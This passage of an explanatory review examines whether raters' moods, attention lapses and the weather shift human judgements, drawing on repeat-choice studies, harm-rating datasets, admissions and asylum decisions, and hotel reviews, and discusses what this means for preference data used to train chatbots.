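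An earlier item can also contain information that the rater needs. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of labelling emotions in 2,574 short clips, cut from recordings of 28 people talking about their lives. Some workers labelled clips from different speakers in random order, while others heard each monologue from start to finish. The second group's labels were closer to how the speakers said they had felt, although those workers agreed with one another slightly less. Similarly, a rater judging the fifth answer in a conversation should remember the first four.

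Mood differs from carry-over mainly in its cause and duration. Carry-over depends on the items that came just before and can change direction from one item to the next. In the Bing data, the influence of a session's first label faded after about ten pages. A mood comes from outside the task or from a long stretch of it, and would affect the whole session regardless of item order. Giving each rater a different order therefore reduces carry-over but not the effect of a mood that many raters share. The two could also merge, since several hours of labelling hateful messages might leave a rater in a low mood that lasts into the evening.

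### Experiments that induce a mood

In the most relevant induced-mood experiment, an older one that Shen and colleagues cite, researchers used music to put healthy volunteers into elated or depressed moods. The more depressed the volunteers felt, the more sadness they saw in faces that were mainly positive or mainly negative. Mood can therefore change what a person perceives in an item, at least when the item is emotional. A rater deciding whether a chatbot's reply sounds cold may face a similar task, but one checking its arithmetic probably does not.

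Mood may also affect which details people take in. Zhang and Jansen, in *Influences of Mood on Information Seeking Behavior*, randomly assigned 58 people to a happy or a sad mood before a search task. The happier participants tended to process more general information, and the sadder ones more specific information. If raters do the same, a sad rater might be more likely to notice that the warm answer about the bread wrongly blames the flour, and so to favour the curt answer, even without caring more about accuracy than usual.

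No published experiment appears to have induced a mood in annotators and then collected toxicity, harm, quality or preference labels. Research on toxicity labels has instead looked at lasting differences between people. For example, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked toxicity ratings of social media posts to raters' identities and beliefs, including racist beliefs. These are unlikely to change within a day, but a study of mood would have to account for them by comparing each rater's labels across moods or by assigning moods at random.

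The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Qiu and colleagues consider it unethical to put workers in a bad mood, but researchers could play upbeat music to half the raters and neutral music to the rest, then have both groups judge the same chatbot answers. Comparing the groups' scores for single answers would show any level shift, and comparing their choices between a warm answer and an accurate one would show any weight shift. A few planted mistakes would show whether one group was reading less carefully.

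### Choosing raters by mood

Some researchers propose using mood to decide who should label what. Qiu and colleagues suggest matching tasks to workers' moods and looking for ways to put people in a pleasant mood before they start. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* proposes a recommender system for active learning, a method in which people label only the examples a model would learn most from. For each example, the system ranks the available annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and selects from those ranked highest.

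The only test of the system was the simulation mentioned earlier, in which artificial annotators labelled five standard datasets, including records of Titanic passengers, breast cancer cases and images of handwritten digits. The system reduced labelling errors compared with a version that ignored mood and fatigue, and it improved the trained model's accuracy by a smaller amount. But the simulation assumed that good moods improve performance, so a system that chose cheerful annotators was bound to look useful. The call-centre results suggest that, for people on fixed pay, it is uncertain whether good moods help or hurt performance.

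For subjective ratings, selecting raters by mood could create a new error. Suppose three-quarters of raters are cheerful and score answers 0.1 points too high, while the rest are gloomy and score them 0.3 points too low. The errors cancel on average. If a company then uses only the cheerful raters, every score rises by 0.1. This does no harm when the same raters score all the models, but if the company adopts the policy after rating one model and before rating another, the second gains an unfair advantage.

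## The same people asked twice: unstable answers in preference data

If mood affects ratings, a person should sometimes give a different answer to the same item on another day. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking people the same question twice, and the result limits how much mood could matter. If 11% of people change their choice between two sessions, then all the differences between the sessions, including mood, shifted the share choosing either option by at most 11 percentage points. Mood is only one possible cause of these changes, since people also misclick, guess, or learn something between sessions.

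### Kidney patients, chosen again and again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

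On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Two answers from the same person will differ more often than that. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently each time, two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If they depart 6% of the time, two answers will differ 11% of the time.

People changed their answers more often on hard choices. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Answers were also less stable among people who took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because noise of a constant size would also reverse close choices more often than clear ones. The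 link with slower decisions supports it better, since careless clicking tends to be fast.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether their priorities had changed. The further apart two sessions were, the less similar their models were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). A weight shift would produce this pattern. Nearly 200 people with fairly stable answers came to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. Another 153, whose answers and models were both unstable, seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each fact. The finding about these 153 is less certain, because 60 choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so someone who answers erratically will seem to have new priorities every session.

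Nobody asked these participants about their mood, but the design would allow a partial test of its effect. A session took about 22 minutes, so a person was probably in much the same mood for both answers to a repeated pair. Answers given two days apart may come from different moods. If mood matters, answers from different sessions should disagree more often than answers from the same session. If 12% of repeats disagreed within sessions and 15% between them, the extra 3 points could reflect mood, sleep, changed priorities and anything else that varies from day to day. The published stability measure combines both kinds of repeat, so this difference can't be calculated from it. Memory could also inflate the difference, because people may recall a choice they made ten minutes ago. To make recall harder, the researchers reordered the facts and varied which patient appeared on the left.

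AI models had more trouble predicting the choices of people who gave unstable answers. The researchers trained models on individual participants' choices, and the best-known type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew as participants made more choices after training, which random slips at a steady rate would not cause.

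### Chatbot answers, three days later

The kidney study concerns moral choices about people, so its results may not carry over to chatbots. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, includes a small retest closer to ordinary preference labelling. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and, for each one, compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that did not.

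Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

The overall figure matches the upper end of the kidney results, since a person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, but the range should be wider because only ten people supplied them all. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could easily be chance, although it is in the same direction as in the kidney results. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been a loss of preference rather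 than a reversal.

### Why close calls change most

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a passing influence should matter most when two answers are nearly equal. Suppose a rater's mood adds 0.2 to the score difference in favour of the warmer answer. Raising both scores equally would leave the difference unchanged, so the mood must be having some other effect, such as making warmth count for more.

| Usual chance of choosing the warm answer | Usual score difference | Chance after adding 0.2 | Change |
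|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 2.20 | 91.7% | 1.7 points |

The same small shift has about three times as much effect on an even split as on a 90% majority. A shift of d in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d when d is small, and p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. The shift is also more likely to change the winner when the choice is close, because any shift creates a majority in an evenly split group, while overturning a 90% majority would take a shift of more than 2.2.

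Random noise is also greatest in close calls. A person with a 50% chance of choosing either answer will change their choice on half of all repeats, even if their mood never changes. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to detect the effect of mood. Suppose a good mood raises the chance of choosing the warm answer to 55% and a bad mood lowers it to 45%. Two choices made in the same mood will differ 49.5% of the time, and two made in opposite moods will differ 50.5% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 20,000 repeats of each kind to distinguish that 1-point difference from chance. If the researcher instead recorded mood and compared how often people chose the warm answer in each mood, about 200 choices per mood would be enough to detect the 10-point difference.

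### Four kinds of response

A person may also change an answer because they had no real preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types by what lies behind them, and illustrate the types with PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a scale of about 100 points. The table gives one of their examples for each type and the number of cases they assigned to it.

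| Type | What lies behind the rating | Scores one person gave the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
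| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 |

There are only 44 cases, and the researchers selected them because the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The cases show that large changes happen, but not how often. The paper also counts pairs of similar rather than identical items. For PRISM, however, it gives two very different rates at the same similarity threshold, 19.9% in the main analysis and 54.9% in a robustness check. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves. Larger preference datasets are even less informative, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

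The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment. They labelled a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to care about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group. They matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation, which might affect how well a cheerful "You're welcome!" fits.

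This scheme has no separate type for mood because mood could contribute to several types. It could tip the score when a person has no real preference, change which quality stands out when they construct a preference, or make them read carelessly. The person who gave the greeting a 10 may have been irritable that day or may have picked a number at random, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

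### Consistent raters and harsher labels

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its raters scored some requests in more than one wording, but never the same wording twice. When the wording changed but the meaning didn't, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

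Only some of these differences cancelled out across raters. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). For the reactor request, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording must have shifted many people's scores in the same direction.

According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. But the 13-point figure is the gap between two groups of raters. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half. If the halves were equal in size and rated the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

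The changes in majority labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent raters, rather than from all raters, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it for 11. The appendix gives these counts but not the number of prompts simulated, so the 18.6% is hard to check.

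The inconsistent raters were more permissive than the others, which suggests that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction. Random errors would have made some scores too high and others too low, and the group's average would have matched everyone else's. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not remove the difference.

This does not show that their moods made them permissive, because the analysis compares different people, some of whom may be more lenient all the time. A mood effect would appear as a change in the same person from one day to another. The researchers found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained very little of the inconsistency, but they did not measure mood.

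The measure of consistency is also indirect. It compares the spread of a person's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across randomly chosen requests. Suppose a strict rater scores every request about self-harm at 95, while another gives 20 to a worried question about warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions. The second rater would look less consistent, even if they would give the same scores again a month later. So part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured consistency.

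True repeats would be more informative, and they need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeats alone would show which raters are unreliable, but not why. If a company also asked raters how they felt at the start of each session, it could check whether their answers changed with their mood.

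### Lapses of attention

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained even among raters who passed attention checks. But a few checks can't guarantee that someone pays attention throughout a session, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) shows with data from an image-labelling task.

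The data come from CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first 100 pictures with their second 100 and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced only one or two falls that large. Other workers did well on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the falls.

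The researchers then chose three of the 18 to simulate human experts whose reliability changes, because their accuracy changed in clear patterns. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for about 20 pictures and then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. These curves show that individual drift can be dramatic, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, and even the full group of 18 is only 0.7% of the workers.

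Moods probably don't explain these curves well. A mood that lasts for hours would not normally affect twenty answers and then disappear, but a distraction might. The task also differs from preference labelling because each picture has a correct label. A fall in accuracy is evidence of an effort shift, but the CIFAR-10H data cannot show whether a person's preferences changed. No worker labelled the same picture twice.

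### Which changes should count

Suppose a rater prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday. A developer could train on the first choice, the second, both or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right decision depends on why the person changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the kidney patients, and their choices alone don't show why. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would favor the later ones.

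Every simple rule therefore gets some cases wrong. Giving more weight to recent choices suits people who are still working out what they think, but it also favours recent choices they made when tired. Treating changes as noise protects the model from slips, but it can erase a considered change of mind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* keeps only clear preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. Those labels should be more reliable, but a model trained only on them may not learn which answers people consider nearly equal.

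Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, fix the task where it causes confusion, and use constructed preferences with caution. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Critics could answer that a statistical model with separate settings for each rater and item would deal with all of this without sorting responses into types. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that such a model would still fail to distinguish a response that contains no information about a person's values from one that contains information only under a particular wording.

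Filtering out unstable raters can skew the labels if their ratings differ systematically from those of other raters. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent raters would produce stricter harm labels. Those labels would be better if the removed raters were careless, but worse if they were drawing finer distinctions between requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would lead to better reward models.

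Asking more than twice would help. Someone who answers A, A, B, B, B has probably changed their mind, while someone who answers A, B, A, B, A is more likely wavering. But a lasting change isn't necessarily well considered, since a tired person's shortcut can become a habit. A temporary change isn't always a mistake, either. If sadness makes people notice specific details, as the search experiment described earlier suggests, a sad rater might catch an error they would miss in a better mood.

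Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. They also suggest pointing out inconsistencies to participants whose answers keep changing. A rater who sees both answers side by side might say that they had overlooked something the first time, or that they no longer cared about something that had mattered to them then. This would be slow, and people can invent reasons after the fact, but it would provide evidence that choices alone do not.

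The answer may also depend on whom the rater is judging for. Someone who asks a chatbot why their bread failed at the end of a miserable day may want the warm answer, and their thumbs-up accurately records what they wanted in that conversation. The developer is wrong only to assume that everyone else wants the same. A paid rater judging answers for other people has no such reason to let a miserable day affect the choice.

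## Weather as a test of mood: life satisfaction, admissions, courts and reviews

Asking people about their mood may change how it affects their work, so some researchers use the weather instead. Rain may lower a person's mood, nobody chooses when it falls, and it has no bearing on the quality of a college applicant or of a hotel visited last month. If raters give equally good applicants or hotels lower scores on rainy days, something irrelevant has affected them, probably their mood.

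Each part of that reasoning can fail. Rain may change mood too little to have a noticeable effect on ratings. People who choose when to rate may rate more on wet days, so wet-day ratings could come from a different mix of people. Rain might also make people tired rather than sad. Because weather follows the seasons, comparing January with July would mix the effects of weather with those of everything else that changes in six months. None of the weather studies involved ratings of AI answers, so applying their findings to chatbot raters is an inference.

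### Telephone calls in sun and rain

The best-known weather experiment is Schwarz and Clore (1983), *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The two psychologists took telephone numbers from the University of Illinois student directory, assigned each to sunny or rainy weather, and waited for suitable days. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003), their account of the work twenty years later, describes the sunny days as the first two of spring after a long grey spell, when students came out to play Frisbee. The rainy days came several days into a new period of low cloud and rain.

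The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and asked how satisfied the students were with their lives. In some calls she did not mention the weather. In others she first asked, as an aside, what it was like there, or explained that the study was about how weather affects mood. Students rated their lives lower on rainy days than on sunny ones, but only if she had not mentioned the weather.

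Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the gap at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That effect is very large, but the study was small, with 84 participants in six groups, or about 14 per group if the groups were equal. Given the group size and the spread of answers Simonsohn calculates, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 points.

Schwarz and Clore had already found a similar pattern in the laboratory. They asked 61 students to describe a happy or a sad event in detail in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Some students heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, others heard that it made people elated, and the rest heard nothing about its effects. Describing a sad event lowered students' ratings of their life satisfaction, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. It lowered their ratings even more when they believed the room should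 have cheered them up. In both experiments, having an explanation for their mood affected people's ratings only when the mood was bad.

### How mood could enter a judgement

Schwarz and Clore explain these results with the feelings-as-information account, in which people mistake their mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging. They don't have to decide consciously that the feeling is relevant, because whatever comes to mind seems relevant until something casts doubt on it. Moods are easy to misread because people rarely think about what caused them. Someone angry about a parking ticket knows what the anger is about, and the feeling may be more likely to affect how they judge unrelated things later, when only irritation is left.

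A rival theory is that mood works through memory. Happy people recall happy events more easily, so their lives seem better to them. The laboratory experiment was well suited to showing such an effect, because the students had just written about a happy or a sad event. But when they could blame the room for their mood, most of the effect of sadness disappeared even though the sad memory was just as fresh, so memory alone could not explain the result.

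Mood may also change how carefully people think. When researchers gave people strong or weak arguments, the sad participants examined the arguments and the happy ones did not. Schwarz and Clore had at first expected sad people to be distracted by trying to explain their mood. In another experiment, sadness reduced the halo effect, in which one good quality raises a person's ratings for unrelated qualities. Schwarz and Clore revised their explanation, proposing that people take a bad mood as a sign of a problem and pay closer attention, but take a good mood as a sign that habits and general knowledge are enough. They acknowledge that this part of their work has been more controversial.

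The theories predict different ratings for the two bread answers. If a sad rater mistakes the mood for dislike, both answers should lose about the same number of points, which is a level shift. If sadness makes the rater read more closely, only the warm but mostly wrong answer should lose points. The memory theory probably matters less here, since the rater doesn't need to recall answers that are on the screen.

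A bad mood does not always lower scores. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on incidental and integral feelings, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it compared badly with the room. The review also cites a finding that people liked funny film clips better after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one.

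The effect of mood also depends on the question raters are asked. Schwarz and Clore discuss experiments in which happy people judged a sad story less successful at making them sad. In their view, these readers still took their good mood as a sign that the story was enjoyable, which counts against a story meant to be sad. A cheerful rater might similarly give a chatbot's condolence letter a high score for quality but a low one for how moving it is.

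### What larger surveys found

Later studies have not found the 1983 weather effect at anything near its original size. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched weather records to an Australian survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. Simonsohn reads their estimate, from 90,000 observations, as basically zero. He also cites Lucas and Lawless, who analyzed about a million Americans and found no effect of weather on life satisfaction.

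Feddersen and colleagues themselves report "robust evidence" that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. The two readings are compatible, because a survey of that size can detect effects too small to matter. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, which uses two large Canadian health surveys, also reports a statistically significant effect that is small compared with the main social and economic influences. Women and people in poor health were more sensitive to the weather.

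One defence of the original result is that the first sunny day of spring should affect people more than an ordinary summer's day. Simonsohn replies that the 1983 gap came mainly from the rainy days, which followed several other rainy days. Lucas and Lawless also found no larger effects from unseasonable or suddenly different weather. Another defence is that people in a long survey may already have attributed their mood to earlier questions. But the Illinois students had been up for hours before the telephone rang, so they also had plenty of other things to attribute their moods to. The later data were not noisier either, since answers in the Australian survey varied slightly less than those in Illinois.

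Simonsohn also notes that people who married in the past year differ from people who were widowed by about 1.5 points on the same scale, less than the supposed difference between sun and rain.

Simonsohn reports Schwarz's objection that the 1983 study was about how people interpret their moods, and that the later surveys did not measure mood. This is a good point, because weather seems to change mood very little. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, reviews several studies of the link, including one in which rain changed the number of positive and negative Facebook posts by only about 1%. *The effects of weather on daily mood* (2008), based on an online diary study of 1,233 people, found that temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative feelings, but only slightly on average.

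In the call-centre study described earlier, rain lowered mood by 0.037 points on a five-point scale. Even if each point of mood changed life satisfaction by a full point out of ten, which would be a strong effect, rain would lower satisfaction by only 0.037 points. With answers as varied as those in the Australian survey, a researcher would need to interview about 26,000 people on wet days and as many on dry days to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

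So 84 students were far too few to measure an ordinary weather effect, and a near-zero result in a large survey doesn't show that mood has no influence. Simonsohn agrees that the failed replications do not refute the theory of mood as information. But there is more direct evidence against a large effect. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, cites several later studies, including one by Yap and colleagues, as showing that passing moods generally have small effects on reports of well-being.

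### Disgust and judgements of harm

Experiments on disgust are closer to the work of rating harmful content. Researchers expose people to something unpleasant but irrelevant, such as a bitter drink, then ask them how wrong various acts are. Several early experiments found harsher judgements after disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined all 50 studies they could find, including unpublished ones.

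The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or just under 3 points on a 100-point harm scale if people's scores had a standard deviation of 25. By comparison, rewording the request about a nuclear reactor changed its average harm score by about 15 points. Landy and Goodwin consider 0.11 an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced the effect. After they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated effect was about zero (−0.01).

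These results make it unlikely that an unpleasant smell or a bad lunch noticeably changes a harm rating. They do not settle whether reading abusive messages for six hours does. The disgust from that reading is much stronger and lasts longer, and it comes from material similar to the next item, so the rater has less reason to discount it.

### Cloud cover and the weight of grades

People face few consequences for answering badly in surveys and laboratory tasks. Simonsohn (2007), in *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, instead studied admissions decisions at an American university known for academic work rather than social life. Two reviewers read each of 682 applications, usually on different days, and each recommended admission or rejection. At least 15 reviewers took part, and their offices had windows. Simonsohn matched the review dates to the city's cloud cover, measured from 0 (clear) to 10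 (completely overcast).

The weather seemed to change how much reviewers relied on the scores that summarised each applicant's academic and social strengths. On cloudy days (above 5 on the scale), a point of academic rating counted for more in the decision than a point of social rating, with weights of 1.79 and 1.12. On sunny days the social rating counted for more, with a weight of 2.41 against 1.46 for the academic rating. The scores themselves did not change with the weather, and reviewers were no less likely to recommend admission on cloudy days.

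Those weights imply very different outcomes for two invented applicants, neither of whom has any special consideration such as outstanding athletic ability. The scores run from 1 to 4.

| Applicant | Academic score | Social score | Chance of a recommendation, cloudy day | Chance of a recommendation, sunny day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studious | 3.5 | 2.0 | 54% | 30% |
| Sociable | 2.5 | 3.0 | 38% | 53% |

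This is a weight shift, and a check on average scores would not have shown it. Similarly, a company's raters could begin to prefer warm answers to accurate ones while their average scores stayed stable from month to month.

The figures in the table exaggerate the likely effect, though, because only 261 of the 1,364 recommendations came from sunny days, which makes the sunny-day weights imprecise. Simonsohn's better test compares the two reviewers of the same application, which removes all differences between applicants. The reviewer who worked under the cloudier sky still gave more weight to academic merit and less to social and special considerations. The second reviewer could see the first one's recommendation and may have followed it, so the comparison might understate the effect. Rain, wind, temperature and the usual cloud cover for the time of year did not explain the result.

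Going from the worst cloud cover for a given applicant to the best changed the predicted chance of a recommendation by an average of 11.9 percentage points. A more typical change in cloud cover, of one standard deviation, changed it by 2.7 points, about as much as a 7.4% improvement in the applicant's academic rating. Both figures average the size of each change, ignoring direction, so random error in the estimated weights would tend to inflate them.

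The 682 applications also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who works on the same day has the same cloud cover. Simonsohn's reported correlation between cloud cover and daily workload implies that the sample covers only about 75 days, and he does not describe any adjustment for the shared weather. The shift towards social qualities on sunny days is statistically clearer than the shift towards grades on cloudy ones, despite the paper's title. The finding is plausible, but it comes from one university and needs repeating elsewhere.

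Even if the shift is real, mood may not have caused it. Gloomier reviewers may have read more analytically and concentrated on the qualities most relevant to a university. But cloudy weather may instead have reminded them of studying, because people study more when the weather is bad. In an experiment that Simonsohn describes, people who had seen a cloudy forecast were better at completing fragments of words like "book" and "student", but not neutral words like "carpet". The theory of mood as information predicted that reviewers would mistake their gloom for dislike of the applicant and reject more people on cloudy days, but rejections did not increase on those days.

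In *Weather to Go to College*, Simonsohn found a similar pattern among 1,284 prospective students. Those who had visited a university on a cloudier day were more likely to enrol. He attributes this to projection bias, in which people assume that what appeals to them now will appeal to them later. A university known for hard work looks more attractive on a grey day. If the students had been in a low mood and mistaken it for dislike of the university, they should have been less likely to enrol.

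### Temperature and asylum decisions

The courts provide far more data, but the weather effect there largely disappeared when another researcher checked it. In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) examined about 207,000 asylum cases in American immigration courts from 2000 to 2004. They reported that a day 10°F (5.6°C) warmer reduced the share of decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55%, or about 1.1 percentage points. Because the judges worked in climate-controlled buildings, Heyes and Saberian suggested that heat acted through mood and willingness to take risks.

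Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the original paper's data. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, was matched with weather from Arlington, Texas. The weather readings were timed in Greenwich Mean Time, all cases from 2001 were missing, and more than a quarter of the cases had ended because the applicant withdrew or abandoned the claim, so no judge had decided them. The table shows how the estimate changed as he corrected the errors and added more years.

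| Analysis | Cases | Change in asylum grants per 10°F, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–04 | 206,924 | −1.07 (0.27) |
| Spamann's corrected version, 2000–04 | 138,938 | −0.39 (0.36) |
| Heyes and Saberian's own correction, without Chinese applicants | about 82,000 | −0.97 (0.48) |
| The same correction with Chinese applicants | 109,798 | −0.37 (0.38) |
| Spamann, 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 (0.13) |
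| Spamann, 1990–2019, without Chinese applicants | 561,132 | +0.29 (0.15) |

In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted that there had been errors but maintained that the main results were "qualitatively unchanged". As the table shows, this depends on leaving out Chinese applicants, whom the original study had included. They argued that these cases were different because many rested on claims of forced population control. Spamann answered that if heat made judges less generous, it should affect those claims too.

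The longer period is the strongest evidence against the original finding. With about three times as many cases, the estimate has the opposite sign, whether or not the sample includes Chinese applicants. The small positive estimate is not good evidence that heat makes judges more lenient, because a more cautious calculation, which allows for similar weather from one month to the next, gives a plausible range of −0.01 to 0.82 points, which includes zero. But every version of the range rules out a fall of 1.1 points.

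Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as a judge might and sided with Spamann. He also found that a secondary result on California parole decisions in 2012–15 did not hold up for 2016–19. Studies of other courts do not support the original claim. Spamann found no sign of a weather effect in American federal sentencing from 1992 to 2003. He reports that Evans and Siminski (2021), in *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, applied similar models to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia, and obtained an equally precise estimate of no effect.

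Which judge heard the case mattered far more than the temperature. Even after adjustment for the kind of case, judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of generosity differed by more than 20 percentage points in how often they granted asylum. Among Bing's raters, scores also differed more from person to person than the average score did over the day. If a company assigns different raters to two models, it should usually check whether one group is harsher before it checks whether the weather affected the ratings.

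In about 40% of the cases in Spamann's data that were decided on their merits, the formal completion date fell after the last hearing. Sometimes the judge had taken the case away to consider it and could choose when to finish. If judges tended to leave difficult refusals for a particular time of year, the weather on the completion date could correlate with the outcome without affecting it. Spamann therefore used the hearing date, which the court sets long in advance. The same problem could arise with raters who choose when to submit their labels, so the time they opened an item would be a better record than the time they submitted it.

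### Rain and hotel reviews

Hotel reviews are more like AI ratings than court cases are, because people score a finished product on a short scale. In *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, Brandes and Dover (2022) combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather at each customer's home and at the hotel. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works, the data covered 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews. On rainy days people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and their ratings were 0.1 points lower. The drop equals 59% of the average rating difference between four-star and five-star hotels.

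The bookings matter because they include customers who never wrote a review. Rain might lower the average by prompting reviews from less satisfied customers who would not otherwise have written one, but this is probably not the whole explanation. If rain adds 6.5% more reviews, the extra ones make up about 6% of the rainy-day total. To lower the average by 0.1 points on their own, they would have to score hotels about 1.6 points below the other reviews. A change in who writes reviews could therefore explain the whole drop only if the extra reviewers were unusually dissatisfied, or if rain also discouraged some satisfied customers from writing.

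Brandes and Dover propose that rain lowers ratings by worsening people's mood and increases the number of reviews by giving people more free time. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* reports that rainy-day reviews were less positive in tone but longer and more detailed. The extra length and detail could come from closer attention in a bad mood or from having more free time.

*How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior* (2022) also found lower ratings in reviews written while it was raining, but it found that customers put less effort into the text, whereas the first study found more. The drop in ratings was smaller when the experience had been good. If that is right, rain lowers the ratings of bad hotels more than those of good ones, which widens the gap between them instead of shifting all ratings equally. The drop appears in two independent sets of reviews, making it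 the best-supported weather effect on real judgements described here. Neither set shows that rain makes people consistently more or less careful.

Whether 0.1 points matters depends on how evenly rainy-day reviews are spread across hotels. If two hotels were equally good, but customers wrote 30% of one hotel's reviews on rainy days and 50% of the other's, their averages would differ by 0.02 points. The full 0.1 would appear only if all of one hotel's reviews came from rainy days and all of the other's from dry ones. That is unlikely over 12 years, but a rating job done in one office in one afternoon could well take place entirely in the same weather.

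Based on the hotel results, Augustin suggests in *Context and Reviews* that websites could ask reviewers about the weather as they write and take the answer into account. In the 1983 telephone interviews, simply asking about the weather removed the difference between sunny and rainy days. A rating company could test this cheaply by asking a random half of its raters the same question. But if rain works by changing who writes a review or by making people tired, drawing attention to it should do little.

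### Separating mood from everything else

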